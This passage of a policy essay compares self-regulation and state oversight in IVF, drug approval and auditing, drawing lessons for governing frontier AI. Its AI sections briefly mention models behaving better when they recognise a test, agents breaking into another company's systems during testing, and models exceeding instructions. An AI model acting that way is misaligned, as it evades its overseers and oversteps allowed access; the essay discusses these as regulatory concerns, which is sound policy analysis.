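American twin rates tracked changes in the technology more closely than changes in the guidance. Through 2009, after five versions of the guidance, fewer than 10 percent of transfers in any age group used a single embryo. The CDC's *Assisted Reproductive Technology Surveillance* for 2016 reports that elective use of a single embryo roughly doubled among women under 35 after 2013. By 2018, two-thirds of all transfers used one embryo. The firm recommendation of 2017 therefore came when the change was well under way. It drew on national data showing that clinics that often transferred one embryo had fewer twins and no significant loss of births, so the reporting law probably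 did help eventually.

Guidance is a more plausible cause of the fall in triplets. ASRM notes that triplet births fell after each new version of the guidance, and single transfers were still rare for much of that time, so better freezing was not the main cause. But embryos were also becoming more likely to survive, which gave doctors less reason to transfer a third, and the timing fits that explanation too.

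Sweden reduced multiple births from IVF without waiting for vitrification, while its clinics still used the older, slower method of freezing embryos. The clinics voluntarily went from transferring three embryos to two in the 1990s, and some had begun transferring one when the health authorities made that the normal rule in 2003. Multiple births fell from about a third of IVF births in the early 1990s to around 5 percent by the mid-2000s, and the chance of having a baby per transfer held steady.

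In 2003 Belgium began covering the laboratory costs of up to six IVF cycles, on the condition that women under 36 receive only one embryo in their first cycle. The HFEA reports that multiple births fell without a drop in birth rates, both in Belgium and in Quebec, which later adopted a similar policy.

Savings from fewer twin births can cover part of the bargain's cost. *The Ethical, Legal, and Social Issues Impacted by Modern Assisted Reproductive Technologies* cites a British study that estimated health care costs at £3,313 for a single birth and £9,122 for twins. At those prices, cutting the twin rate from 25 percent to 10 percent would save about £870 per birth.

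This evidence suggests that professional guidance works slowly when clinics and patients must give something up to follow it, and quickly once technology removes that sacrifice. Binding rules and public money can get results sooner, but they may have been easier to introduce in Sweden and Belgium because doctors there already largely agreed with them.

### Where guidance has less hold

Some intended parents pay a gestational carrier, a woman who carries a pregnancy for somebody else. Transferring more than one embryo can raise their chance of a baby, but the carrier bears the medical risk. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM) describes CDC data on more than 30,000 carrier cycles, in which 78.6 percent of transfers involved more than one embryo and 34 percent of deliveries were twins. Between 2014 and 2016, nearly half of transfers to carriers with donor eggs still involved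 more than one embryo. ASRM now strongly recommends transferring a single embryo to every carrier, but the parents who pay for the treatment have a reason to want more.

Optional extras are another weak point in both Britain and the United States. Clinics often inject a single sperm into each egg, a technique developed for male infertility. Sunderam and colleagues report that American clinics used it in 75.7 percent of IVF procedures in 2018, although ASRM questions its benefit when the sperm are normal. ASRM also says the value of routinely testing embryos for abnormal chromosome numbers is unclear. The test may still help some older patients, because transferring one embryo that passes can give them about the same chance of pregnancy as transferring two untested ones. The HFEA rates the evidence for such extras on its website but has limited power to stop clinics from selling them.

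Investors' growing role could make extras harder to restrain. Clinics affiliated with private equity firms performed 13.3 percent of American IVF cycles in 2013 and 54 percent in 2023, according to HealthDay's *Substantial Uptick Seen in Private Equity-Affiliated Fertility Clinics Since 2013* (2026). Twin rates fell sharply over the same decade, so these owners do not seem to have prevented progress on the most visible measure, but birth statistics do not show unnecessary tests as clearly.

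Storage failures are rarer and more devastating. In March 2018 a freezer failure at a Cleveland hospital destroyed more than 4,000 eggs and embryos, and a tank at a San Francisco clinic failed the same weekend. Patients could sue, and a jury later awarded five of the San Francisco patients about $15 million, with the tank's manufacturer responsible for most of it. But no federal agency licenses embryo storage as the HFEA does. In 2024 a Nashville clinic closed abruptly, leaving patients unsure what had happened to their eggs and embryos.

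British clinics have also lost embryos, but they must tell the regulator, the HFEA, which can act before a lawsuit ends. The HFEA received 792 incident reports in 2024/25, up from 581 the year before. None of the 792 was in the most serious category. Most of the rise was in minor incidents, so it may partly reflect better reporting. In March 2024 the HFEA suspended a London clinic's license after freezing errors left a small number of embryos unrecoverable.

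Liability for lost embryos can change quickly. In February 2024, Alabama's Supreme Court allowed families to sue a clinic for the wrongful death of their stored embryos. Several clinics stopped offering IVF, and within weeks the legislature gave clinics broad immunity. Snead and Levin defend the ruling and object to the immunity. The episode shows how quickly lawmakers may protect an industry from lawsuits when voters would otherwise lose a service they want.

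### Choosing embryos for traits

Companies now offer to rank embryos by polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many genes to predict traits such as disease risk, height or intelligence. The predictions are weak. Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would raise IQ by about 2.5 points on average, and the chosen child could easily have a lower IQ than a rejected embryo would have had. Parents would wait years to see how their child developed and would still not know whether the test had worked.

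In 2024, the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics advised against offering this screening, but American companies sell it and no federal law prohibits them from doing so. Snead and Levin also cite a study that found that 73 percent of American clinics offered sex selection for non-medical reasons.

British law permits embryo testing only for serious conditions that the HFEA has approved, and forbids choosing a child's sex for social reasons. But the Guardian reported in December 2025 that some British patients were asking clinics for their embryos' genetic data and sending it to an American company to have the embryos ranked. Regulators can use national licensing to control clinics more easily than to control what patients do with their data.

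### Editing embryos

Editing changes an embryo's genes instead of choosing among embryos, and a resulting child could pass the changes on. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited, despite wide professional agreement that this was unsafe. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. In May 2025 three international societies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on using the technique to create children.

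American clinics' restraint is poor evidence for self-regulation, because the clinics also face a legal barrier. Since 2015 Congress has used the FDA's annual budget to stop the agency from considering trials that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. ASRM's *The U.S. Federal Government and Reproductive Health* describes a separate rule that bars federal money for research that creates or destroys embryos. Neither measure bans private laboratory research. British law is firmer, since it forbids placing an embryo with edited nuclear DNA in the womb.

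Several companies are exploring embryo editing despite professional disapproval. Preventive, a San Francisco start-up, announced almost $30 million in funding in late 2025 to study whether embryo editing can prevent inherited disease. Its backers include Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The company said it would not try to create a child until research had shown the method to be safe. Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio announced similar ambitions that year. The Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive had considered working in countries that allow embryo editing, such as the United Arab Emirates. Professional societies would have few ways to penalize a company that did so.

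### What defenders of self-regulation get right

A fixed legal limit on how many embryos doctors may transfer cannot suit every patient. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine's 2021 guidance lets doctors transfer up to three embryos grown for five or six days to a woman of 41 or 42 with a poor outlook, because each embryo is unlikely to survive. Doctors may exceed that number in rare cases if they record why. A regulator can also allow exceptions, as the UK's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority did in 2003, but doctors can revise their own guidance without waiting for a minister.

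Politicians can also write dangerous rules. A 2004 Italian law let clinics fertilize no more than three eggs at a time, required them to transfer every resulting embryo together, and banned most embryo freezing. Lawmakers wanted to protect embryos, but the law raised young women's risk of the triplet pregnancies that doctors elsewhere were trying to prevent. Italy's Constitutional Court struck down the limit in 2009.

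American doctors have reason to fear something similar. A Tennessee bill of 2025 would have prohibited genetic testing to select embryos and limited how many eggs a clinic could fertilize. ASRM has also publicized an article arguing that new reporting duties proposed in Arkansas, Texas and Oklahoma could make it easier to treat embryos as legal persons. Clinics cannot always tell in advance whether a reporting rule will serve safety or a campaign against fertility treatment itself.

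Cost is also a fair concern, because patients ultimately pay for licenses and inspections, and many already struggle to afford IVF. In Britain, where the NHS funded 28 percent of cycles in 2024, most patients pay the regulator's treatment fee through their clinic's bill. The fee is small compared with the price of a cycle, and even smaller compared with the cost of caring for premature twins.

But private control also involves value judgments, made by people nobody elected. Ducharme (2026) reports in *Many IVF Clinics Set Age Limits. Doctors and Policymakers Are Pushing Back* that many American clinics refuse patients in their fifties and may turn away younger ones whose treatment seems unlikely to work. Some of these refusals protect patients' health, but clinics also have a reason to refuse patients who might lower their published success rates.

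Tennessee eventually combined professional self-regulation with state licensing. A law signed in May 2026 requires fertility clinics to belong to SART before the state will certify them. ASRM (2026) says it helped develop the bill as an alternative to the stricter one and hired a lobbyist to work on the issue. The law makes expulsion from SART a serious penalty, much as compulsory membership strengthens FINRA's penalties. It also requires every clinic in the state to join an organization whose parent society, ASRM, lobbied for the law, so officials have reason to watch SART's fees and decisions closely.

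### Who counts the births now

The federal part of the American system has weakened. In April 2025 the government dismissed the CDC's six-person fertility data team (Axios, *As Trump administration champions IVF, it cuts key CDC staff*, 2025). Congress has since directed the CDC to restore the program's staff and publish more about complications among patients and egg donors. By November 20, 2026, the CDC had released data for 2022 but no annual report for that year, according to the Congressional Research Service, and it had not begun publishing the additional information.

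SART kept collecting data and published its 2024 figures in March 2026. This is a real strength of self-regulation, since the private registry kept running after a political decision halted the public one. But it covered only 364 of the country's roughly 500 clinics. A clinic outside SART can now avoid public comparison without appearing in a current federal list of clinics that failed to report.

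### The five conditions and frontier AI

| Condition | American clinics | British clinics |
|---|---|---|
| Harm shows soon and people can trace it | Yes for multiple births, no for trait screening | The same |
| Those harmed can punish the firm | Partly; patients can leave or sue, children mostly cannot | Partly, and patients can also complain to the HFEA |
| Firms share one reputation | Partly; a scandal can bring restrictions on all | Partly |
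| A public backstop exists | Weakly, through medical boards and lawsuits | Yes, the HFEA |
| Outsiders can check compliance | For births, mostly through SART; much less for storage and extras | Yes, through inspections and verified data |

American professional guidance eventually succeeded in reducing multiple births, but conditions were unusually favorable. A multiple birth was obvious within nine months, and the patients who chose the number of embryos would also raise the children. An AI developer that releases a dangerous model may get no such early, clear evidence of harm, and the people it harms may never have dealt with it. Gestational carriers, who carry pregnancies for other people, are a closer comparison than ordinary patients, and progress for them was slower.

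The lesson about measurement applies more directly to AI. Customers can easily compare models on programming or mathematics tests, as patients could compare pregnancy rates. If published scores ignored how often a model exceeded its instructions, they would reward developers for tolerating that behavior. A score that combined performance with conduct could reduce the temptation to tolerate ordinary faults, but it would not reflect a rare catastrophe. Outsiders would also need to verify the scores, and a model's conduct is harder to verify than a birth.

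Better embryo freezing let clinics be careful without losing many pregnancies, and most then needed little persuading. Public money might help in a similar way by funding research that makes AI models safer without making them less useful or delaying their release, which could have the same effect on developers. Sweden's experience is a reason not to wait for such research, since Swedish clinics reduced the danger with the technology they already had.

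## Pharmaceuticals: from a private seal to state approval

American doctors first tried to control the drug trade through a professional body with no legal power, as they later did with fertility treatment. At the start of the twentieth century, a company could sell a medicine without testing it or disclosing its ingredients. *The Role of the Food and Drug Administration in Drug Development* reports that Congress banned false statements about ingredients and purity in 1906 and false claims of healing on labels in 1912. Neither law required a company to test a drug before selling it.

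### A seal backed by advertising

In 1905 the American Medical Association (AMA), the main doctors' organization, set up a Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry. *Letter from Chicago* (Simmons, 1905), by the editor of the AMA's journal, explained that the council was technically a committee to advise him on advertisements but would judge drugs whether or not their makers wanted to advertise.

A maker had to declare a drug's composition, and the association's laboratory checked the declaration. *The Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry, Present and Future* (Puckner, 1919) lists two further requirements: the maker could not make untrue or grossly exaggerated claims, and the drug had to show "promise of having therapeutic value". This standard was modest because a drug could show promise without a controlled trial. The council described the drugs it accepted in an annual book, *New and Nonofficial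 Remedies*. Makers paid nothing for the examination. The association's publications covered the cost, according to *The American Medical Association's Work for Consumer Protection* by Fishbein, the next editor of the association's journal.

The council's main sanction was to keep a drug out of the journal's advertising pages. This mattered to companies that sold through doctors, but they could advertise elsewhere. Only a few of the roughly 250 American medical journals refused advertisements for patent medicines in 1905. The association asked the others to turn away drugs that the council had not approved, and *Advertising Unofficial Preparations* (1908) answered that the independent medical press had "many and excellent reasons" to decline. *Inconsistency, Thou Art—A State Medical Journal* (1907) accused an ally, the Michigan medical society's journal, of carrying advertisements that broke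 its own rules.

Some critics thought the council had too much power. *Look for the Union Label* (1907) compared its approval to a trade union's label and warned of a boycott against manufacturers that refused to submit. The association had promised not to treat a drug's absence from the book as a mark against it, but a California medical journal was already telling doctors to be suspicious of unlisted products. The complaint has some force, because a private body that can shut a product out of a market needs somebody to hear appeals. However, the council's seal could influence manufacturers only if they minded losing it.

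Fishbein credited the association's work with "vast savings in health and life", though he was not a neutral judge and gave no figures. The council probably did improve the drugs that doctors prescribed, because a company that lied about ingredients now risked exposure by a competent laboratory. It had much less influence over medicines that were advertised in newspapers and sold directly to the public. The association investigated those too, but could do little more than publish what it found.

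The association's income came from the companies whose products it judged. *Diabetic Bread, Goat Milk Formula, Soda, Sun Lamps, and Cigarettes*, from CSTS, a University of Alabama center that studies the tobacco industry, describes how drug advertising paid a growing share of the association's costs after 1924. A sister committee required makers of infant formula to advertise only to the medical profession, and formula became one of the most advertised products in the association's journal. In 1955 the association abandoned the seal and began letting drugs be advertised in the journal without the council's acceptance. Its advertising income then rose steeply. By then federal officials were reviewing the safety of new drugs, which made the council partly redundant, but no public agency yet checked whether the drugs worked.

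### Two disasters and two laws

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. The company had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison related to antifreeze, and 105 people died. The AMA's laboratory identified the poison, but the product had never carried the council's seal and did not need it to be sold. Federal officials could seize the product only because it was labeled an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the company would have broken no federal law.

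Before 1938, officials had to catch dangerous drugs after they reached the market. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of that year required a company to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. The company could begin selling after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected.

Thalidomide, a sedative, tested this arrangement. *Pediatric melanoma* notes in its history of drug law that German authorities had allowed the drug to be sold without a prescription, and that in 1961 it was found to have severely malformed thousands of newborns. In the United States, it never went on sale because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly found the application incomplete and asked for more evidence of safety. American officials recorded 17 affected births, compared with roughly 10,000 worldwide. Whether state approval protected the public therefore depended heavily on how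 determined the reviewer was.

Even so, American law let companies give an unapproved drug to qualified investigators as long as they labeled it as experimental, and the company behind thalidomide had supplied it to more than 1,000 doctors. *Orphans in the Market* explains that Senator Estes Kefauver's bill to lower drug prices was struggling until the tragedy revived it in a different form. The amendments of 1962 dropped most of the measures on prices. They required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and gave the FDA control over trials in people. Companies also had to wait for the agency's approval, whereas previously they could sell a drug if the agency didn't object.

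*Phenylbutazone (Bute, PBZ, EPZ)* describes Britain's response to thalidomide, which included a Committee on Safety of Drugs and a "yellow card" system for reporting bad reactions. At first the committee had no legal power, but drug companies promised not to sell a new medicine without its agreement. They largely kept that promise until compulsory licensing began in 1971. Thalidomide was still fresh in memory, and the companies knew that a law would follow if they broke their promise.

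### What the 1962 law cost

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that the amendments had done more harm than good. American companies introduced about 42 new drugs a year between 1951 and 1962, and about 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. Peltzman estimated from the size of the drug market that the number would have stayed roughly the same without the law, and he attributed the whole shortfall to the amendments. After allowing for the money patients no longer wasted on useless drugs, he put the net cost at the equivalent of a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases.

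Critics objected that a model based on market size could not separate the law's effect from other changes around 1962. The number of new drugs had begun to fall before the amendments passed. Thalidomide had made companies and doctors more cautious, and researchers may have exhausted the easiest discoveries. Peltzman's count also gave a minor variation on an existing drug the same weight as a breakthrough.

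A comparison with Britain gives a better estimate of the law's effect. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas found in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978) that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain, where the rules were lighter. If causes common to both countries reduced productivity to a third, American regulation may have halved what remained. That is a large effect, but much smaller than Peltzman's method implied. The estimate depends on the assumption that regulation was the only relevant difference between the two countries.

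Peltzman judged a drug's worth partly by whether doctors kept prescribing it, reasoning that they would soon abandon a useless one. The FDA asked outside experts to review about 3,400 drug products that had entered the market between 1938 and 1962, and more than 1,000 turned out not to be effective for their claimed uses. Doctors had prescribed some of these for many years, which suggests that experience alone was a poor test. Patients often recover without treatment, so a doctor who sees a few dozen of them cannot easily tell whether the drug helped.

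Later research measured delay more directly. A 1992 law let the FDA charge companies fees, hire more reviewers and work to deadlines. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008) that the resulting faster access to drugs saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Drugs that the agency approved in that period and later withdrew for safety reasons led to the loss of at most 56,000 years. But in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely than others to run into serious safety problems later. Hiring more reviewers seems to have been well worth it, but rushing them to meet deadlines was risky.

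Neither result measures the harm that approval prevents by discouraging companies from submitting bad drugs, or the benefit lost when they abandon good ones. These effects could easily be larger than those the studies measured.

The FDA also has less control over a drug once it is on the market. To speed access, the agency lets companies finish some studies after approval, and *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) reports that many of these studies are late. RAPS's *Study* is more favorable, reporting that companies eventually completed the required or promised studies for nearly nine in ten drugs. Both can be right, because some studies may finish years late. But once a drug is approved, a late study no longer holds up the company's sales, and patients take the drug without the study's results.

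### Trial results: journal editors and the law

A company can make a useless drug look effective by hiding failed trials. Suppose the drug has a 5 percent chance of appearing to work in any one trial. If the company runs ten trials, there is about a 40 percent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) that the drug will appear to work in at least one, and the company could publish only that one. A public register of trials makes this harder because doctors can see that the other nine took place.

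By 2005, US law already required companies to register some trials of drugs for serious conditions. An international group of medical journal editors went further and refused to consider any trial for publication unless the researchers had registered it, setting a deadline of September 13. *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) compared the American register before and after the deadline. The number of registered studies rose by 73 percent in under five months, from 13,153 to 22,714. Trials from universities, foundations and similar bodies rose from 273 to 4,825. Company trials outside the FDA's process for experimental drugs, which the law did not cover, rose from 77 to 1,348.

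The editors succeeded because they controlled publication, which researchers badly wanted, and could check compliance by asking for a registration number. They had less success with the quality of the entries. Companies left the field for a trial's main outcome blank in 24 percent of the trials they registered during those months. Pfizer filled it in for 221 of its 224 trials and Novartis for 8 of its 239. A company that does not state its main outcome in advance can choose the most flattering result afterward, which defeats much of the purpose of registering.

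In 2007 Congress required companies and universities to report the results of many trials on the public register within a year of completing the main measurements. The FDA can now fine them more than $10,000 a day if they don't. After officials clarified the rules, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked all 4,209 trials due by September 2019. Researchers had reported 40.9 percent on time and 63.8 percent at all. Companies did better than universities, and the federal government's own trials did worst, at 31.4 percent on time. Once a trial was overdue, however, companies were less likely than other sponsors to report it eventually, as one might expect if they were holding back the results they most disliked.

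Compliance may have improved a little since then. In 2026 the FDA estimated that 29.6 percent of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no reported results, and it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. TranspariMED, which campaigns for open trial results, cites an independent tracker's figure of 21.5 percent in *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial*. The figures differ partly because officials must often search a trial's files to learn whether the law covers it, which also slows enforcement.

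Officials have hardly used their power to punish sponsors that fail to report trial results. *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies* puts the maximum fine as of October 2025 at $14,724 a day for each study, or about $5.4 million for a year's delay. But the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page lists eight formal notices of noncompliance since 2021 and no fines. Fierce Biotech's *FDA urges clinical trial sponsors to report the results of their studies* counts 232 preliminary notices in 13 years, or about 18 a year, while the 2026 reminders alone concerned more than 3,000 trials. Russo (2026) reports in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* that the agency sent two more formal notices in October 2026.

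The campaign group UAEM found that the few notices the FDA did send were very successful at getting trial results reported. DeVito and colleagues found that reporting rose steeply as trials approached the legal deadline, so a legal duty probably has some effect even when a fine is unlikely.

The FDA also had a harder task than the journals. Registering a trial takes little work and reveals no bad news, whereas reporting results takes more work and may hurt sales. Journals could not have forced companies to reveal failed trials, because a company that wants to hide a result has no reason to submit it to a journal. The FDA could have forced them to, but it did not use its strongest penalty.

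### Marketing codes in Britain and Sweden

Drug companies also police one another's advertising. In Britain and Sweden, the medicines agencies are responsible for enforcing the law on drug promotion but have delegated much of that work to bodies set up by the industry's trade associations. This comes close to supervised self-regulation. Half the members of each country's appeal body represent the industry, and the rest include doctors and members of the public.

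Zetterqvist, Merlo and Mulinari (2015), in *Complaints, Complainants, and Rulings Regarding Drug Promotion*, examined rulings by the drug industry's self-regulatory bodies in Britain and Sweden from 2004 to 2012. The bodies found breaches in 597 British and 536 Swedish cases, more than one a week in each country. Most concerned misleading promotion. The bodies treated nearly a fifth of the cases as particularly serious, and seven companies each committed more than ten serious breaches.

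The charges averaged only €765,000 a year in Britain and €447,000 in Sweden for the whole industry, or about €51 and €140 per €1 million of sales. A misleading campaign that raised a company's sales by even a tenth of a percent would usually have been worth the risk. The British body could also reprimand a company publicly, audit it or have it suspended from the trade association, but it used suspension only three times.

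A large number of rulings can also mean that a system is working. Swedish companies had to send the examiner their advertisements, between about 2,700 and 4,700 a year, and the examiner's own checks led to 47 percent of cases. In Britain such checks produced two cases in nine years, and the British body depended on complaints from competitors, doctors and others. It would presumably have found more breaches if it had monitored as actively as Sweden, so the similar totals do not show that companies in the two countries behaved equally well.

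Inspecting advertisements does not catch misconduct that happens in conversation. A sales representative may, for example, recommend a drug for a use that regulators have not approved, which is called off-label promotion. Vilhelmsson, Davis and Mulinari (2016), in *Pharmaceutical Industry Off-label Promotion and Self-regulation*, compared British rulings on the practice with American cases that whistleblowers had started. American law gives whistleblowers a share of the money the government recovers. In 2012, GlaxoSmithKline paid $3 billion to settle charges that included off-label promotion. But several companies offended again after large settlements, so heavier fines are not a complete remedy.

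The table rates the AMA's council before 1938 and the two marketing codes against the five conditions for self-regulation.

| Condition | Drugs under the AMA's council | British and Swedish marketing codes |
|---|---|---|
| Harm shows soon and people can trace it | Yes for a fast poison, no for a useless drug | Rarely; a patient seldom learns that an advertisement misled the doctor |
| Those harmed can punish the firm | Weakly; some could sue, but most could not judge a drug | Weakly; competitors complain more easily than patients |
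| Firms share one reputation | Partly; makers that sold through doctors wanted to stand apart from quacks | Partly |
| A public backstop exists | Weakly; the law reached false labels but not untested drugs | Yes, the medicines agencies, though Britain's made only seven complaints in nine years |
| Outsiders can check compliance | Yes for ingredients, much less for whether a drug worked | Yes for printed advertisements, less for private conversations |

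### Could the state approve AI models?

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell consider whether approval regulation suits frontier AI. They define it as a system in which a company must run a minimum set of experiments and the government licenses the product partly on the results. They think it fits frontier AI badly in several ways. Officials would struggle to define the product, and nobody can reliably estimate the probability of some harms. The harms could also spread beyond the person using the model, and many parties help build and adapt it. But they think better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could overcome some of these problems.

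A drug stays the same after approval, but a developer may update an AI model every few weeks, and a customer can retrain it or connect it to new tools. The FDA already handles a mild version of this problem with medical devices that use AI. It had approved more than 800 of them by May 2024, according to *Certified Safe*. The FDA can approve a plan for future changes along with the device, so the maker doesn't have to apply again for each update. That suits software that reads X-rays, because its task stays the same. A frontier developer could not describe its next model's abilities so precisely, but a rule could require a new review whenever training or new tools made a model much more capable.

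The FDA approves a drug for a defined use, such as lowering blood pressure, while a general model has too many uses to test. An AI agency could limit itself to a few catastrophic risks, such as whether a model would help an amateur make a biological weapon. This would resemble the 1938 law, which required evidence of safety, more than the 1962 law, which added evidence of efficacy. Efficacy testing accounts for much of the cost of developing a drug, but customers have less need of an official test for AI because they can find out fairly quickly whether a model writes good software. However, if the agency wanted to accept some risk in return for large benefits, it would need evidence of the benefits too.

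Measuring safety is the harder problem. If a drug causes no serious reaction in *n* patients, statisticians can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. A trial of 3,000 patients with no serious reactions can therefore rule out a rate above about one in 1,000. If an agency sent a model a million test requests and received no dangerous answers, the true rate could still be three in a million, or 3,000 dangerous answers a day if people sent it a billion requests a day. The formula also assumes that the test requests resemble real ones, but attackers look for unusual requests that work. Unlike a drug, a model may also recognize a test and behave better during it.

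Approval just before sale would also come too late for some dangers, because a model can break into another company's systems during testing, as OpenAI's agents did. Under US drug law, a company has had to go to the FDA since 1962 before first testing a new drug on people, not just before selling it. An AI law could likewise require permission before a developer trains a very powerful model or uses it internally, as some current proposals would.

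An AI agency would have to work much faster than the FDA, whose usual target for reviewing a new drug is about ten months. By then a leading AI model could be out of date. A version of the 1938 rule might suit AI better, letting a developer release its model unless the agency objected within 60 days. But an agency without enough experts would approve models by missing its deadline. Kelsey could hold back thalidomide because she could recognize weak evidence and had the power to restart the 60-day period.

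The best argument for approval is that it produces evidence that would not otherwise exist. Drug companies pay for large trials because they cannot sell a drug without them, and they finish studies more slowly once it is on sale. AI developers would have the same reason to pay for better tests if their next release depended on the results. *Certified Safe* favors seriously considering approval for frontier AI, but lists preparations that governments should pursue first. A license based on poor tests could be worse than none, because customers might take it as proof of safety and courts as evidence that the developer had been careful.

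## Who chooses and pays the checker

An agency that licensed AI models would probably rely on hired auditors for much of the testing. Company boards and insurers would hire them too. In nearly every scheme proposed so far, the developer chooses and pays its own auditor, so it can give a lenient auditor more work and drop a strict one. The White House accord works this way, and Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, expects developers to choose and pay the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers too.

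Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $4 million a year from one developer and expects to keep the contract for five more years. If a critical report gives it a 50 percent chance of losing the contract, reporting honestly costs it $10 million on average. If a softened report has a one in 20 chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed $200 million to make honesty more profitable, and few evaluators have that much to lose.

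AI evaluators already feel this pressure. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote California's law on registering auditors, says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Developers' employees may feel it too. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI dismissed three people in October 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

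An auditor also has a reason to be strict, because its approval loses value if it gets a reputation for approving anything. Arthur Andersen's clients abandoned it after the collapse of Enron, the energy company whose accounts it had approved. But Scholl points out in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that governments have since avoided putting large accounting firms out of business because so few remain. The accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, faced a fine of just $745,000.

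### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best direct test of a remedy is a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, and described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996, plants there that are likely to pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly audit by an auditor they hire themselves. An auditor could not check the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose its certificate for a false report. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that would have cost around 40,000 rupees to do properly at a textile plant, so many auditors evidently skipped some of the measurements.

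The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose 233 of them at random and changed four things at once:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the auditors' readings.
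4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other 240 plants kept the old system. Near the end, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of these plants, without warning the auditors, so the researchers could see how honest ordinary audits were. Auditors had reported 7 percent of the plants as over the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found 59 percent over it. Most of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, where they would attract little attention.

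Across all pollutants, 29 percent of ordinary audit readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut false reports by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent of readings. Auditors who worked under both systems in the same year reported more pollution at the plants that had not hired them, so the improvement did not come merely from recruiting more honest auditors.

The plants also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than under the old system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and it fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 when Duflo and colleagues capped extreme readings. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of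 the cuts. Those plants faced the greatest risk from an accurate report, since the regulator mostly reserved closure and loss of electricity for plants far over the limit.

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the reformed group got all of them. There is some evidence that accuracy pay mattered, since the pollution that auditors reported jumped when it began in the second year. But the researchers had not randomized its timing, so something else may have contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the changes support one another. Central payment without assignment would still let a plant choose a lenient auditor, and higher pay without re-checks might raise auditors' incomes without making their reports more accurate. The engineers might also have started colluding with the auditors if the scheme had run for longer than two years.

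### Company auditors after Enron

American accountants relied on peer review until 2002, with each big firm examining another's work every three years. In January 2002, a month after Enron went bankrupt, Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a clean peer review report. Andersen had earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit supervised by the SEC. The PCAOB decides who may audit public companies, and it can investigate and fine auditors. Its inspectors visit the largest firms every year and choose which audits to examine. A levy, mostly on public companies, pays for its work.

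Companies still choose and pay their own auditors, though a committee of independent directors must now make the choice. Three former SEC chairmen also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. The reform resembles the re-checks in Gujarat, but it lacks the random assignment and central payment used there.

Audits seem to have improved. In 2016, Phillip Lamoreaux studied foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States. He compared auditors open to American inspection with those in countries, including China, that had kept inspectors out. Those open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. In 2020, Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found that investors reacted more strongly to a company's unexpected profits after its auditor came under the new inspection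 regime, which suggests they trusted the figures more. Neither study measures fraud directly, and countries that keep inspectors out may differ in other ways.

The inspectors still found serious deficiencies in 46 percent of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024. They deliberately pick riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. More than 600 small auditors also left the market after the reform. Those auditors tended to do worse work than the ones that stayed, but a similar loss would be harder to absorb in a field that began with only a few auditors.

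Inspectors can be compromised too, and unannounced re-checks work only if firms don't learn in advance what will be checked. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, hired people from the oversight board and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. It paid $50 million to settle the SEC's case in 2019.

### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

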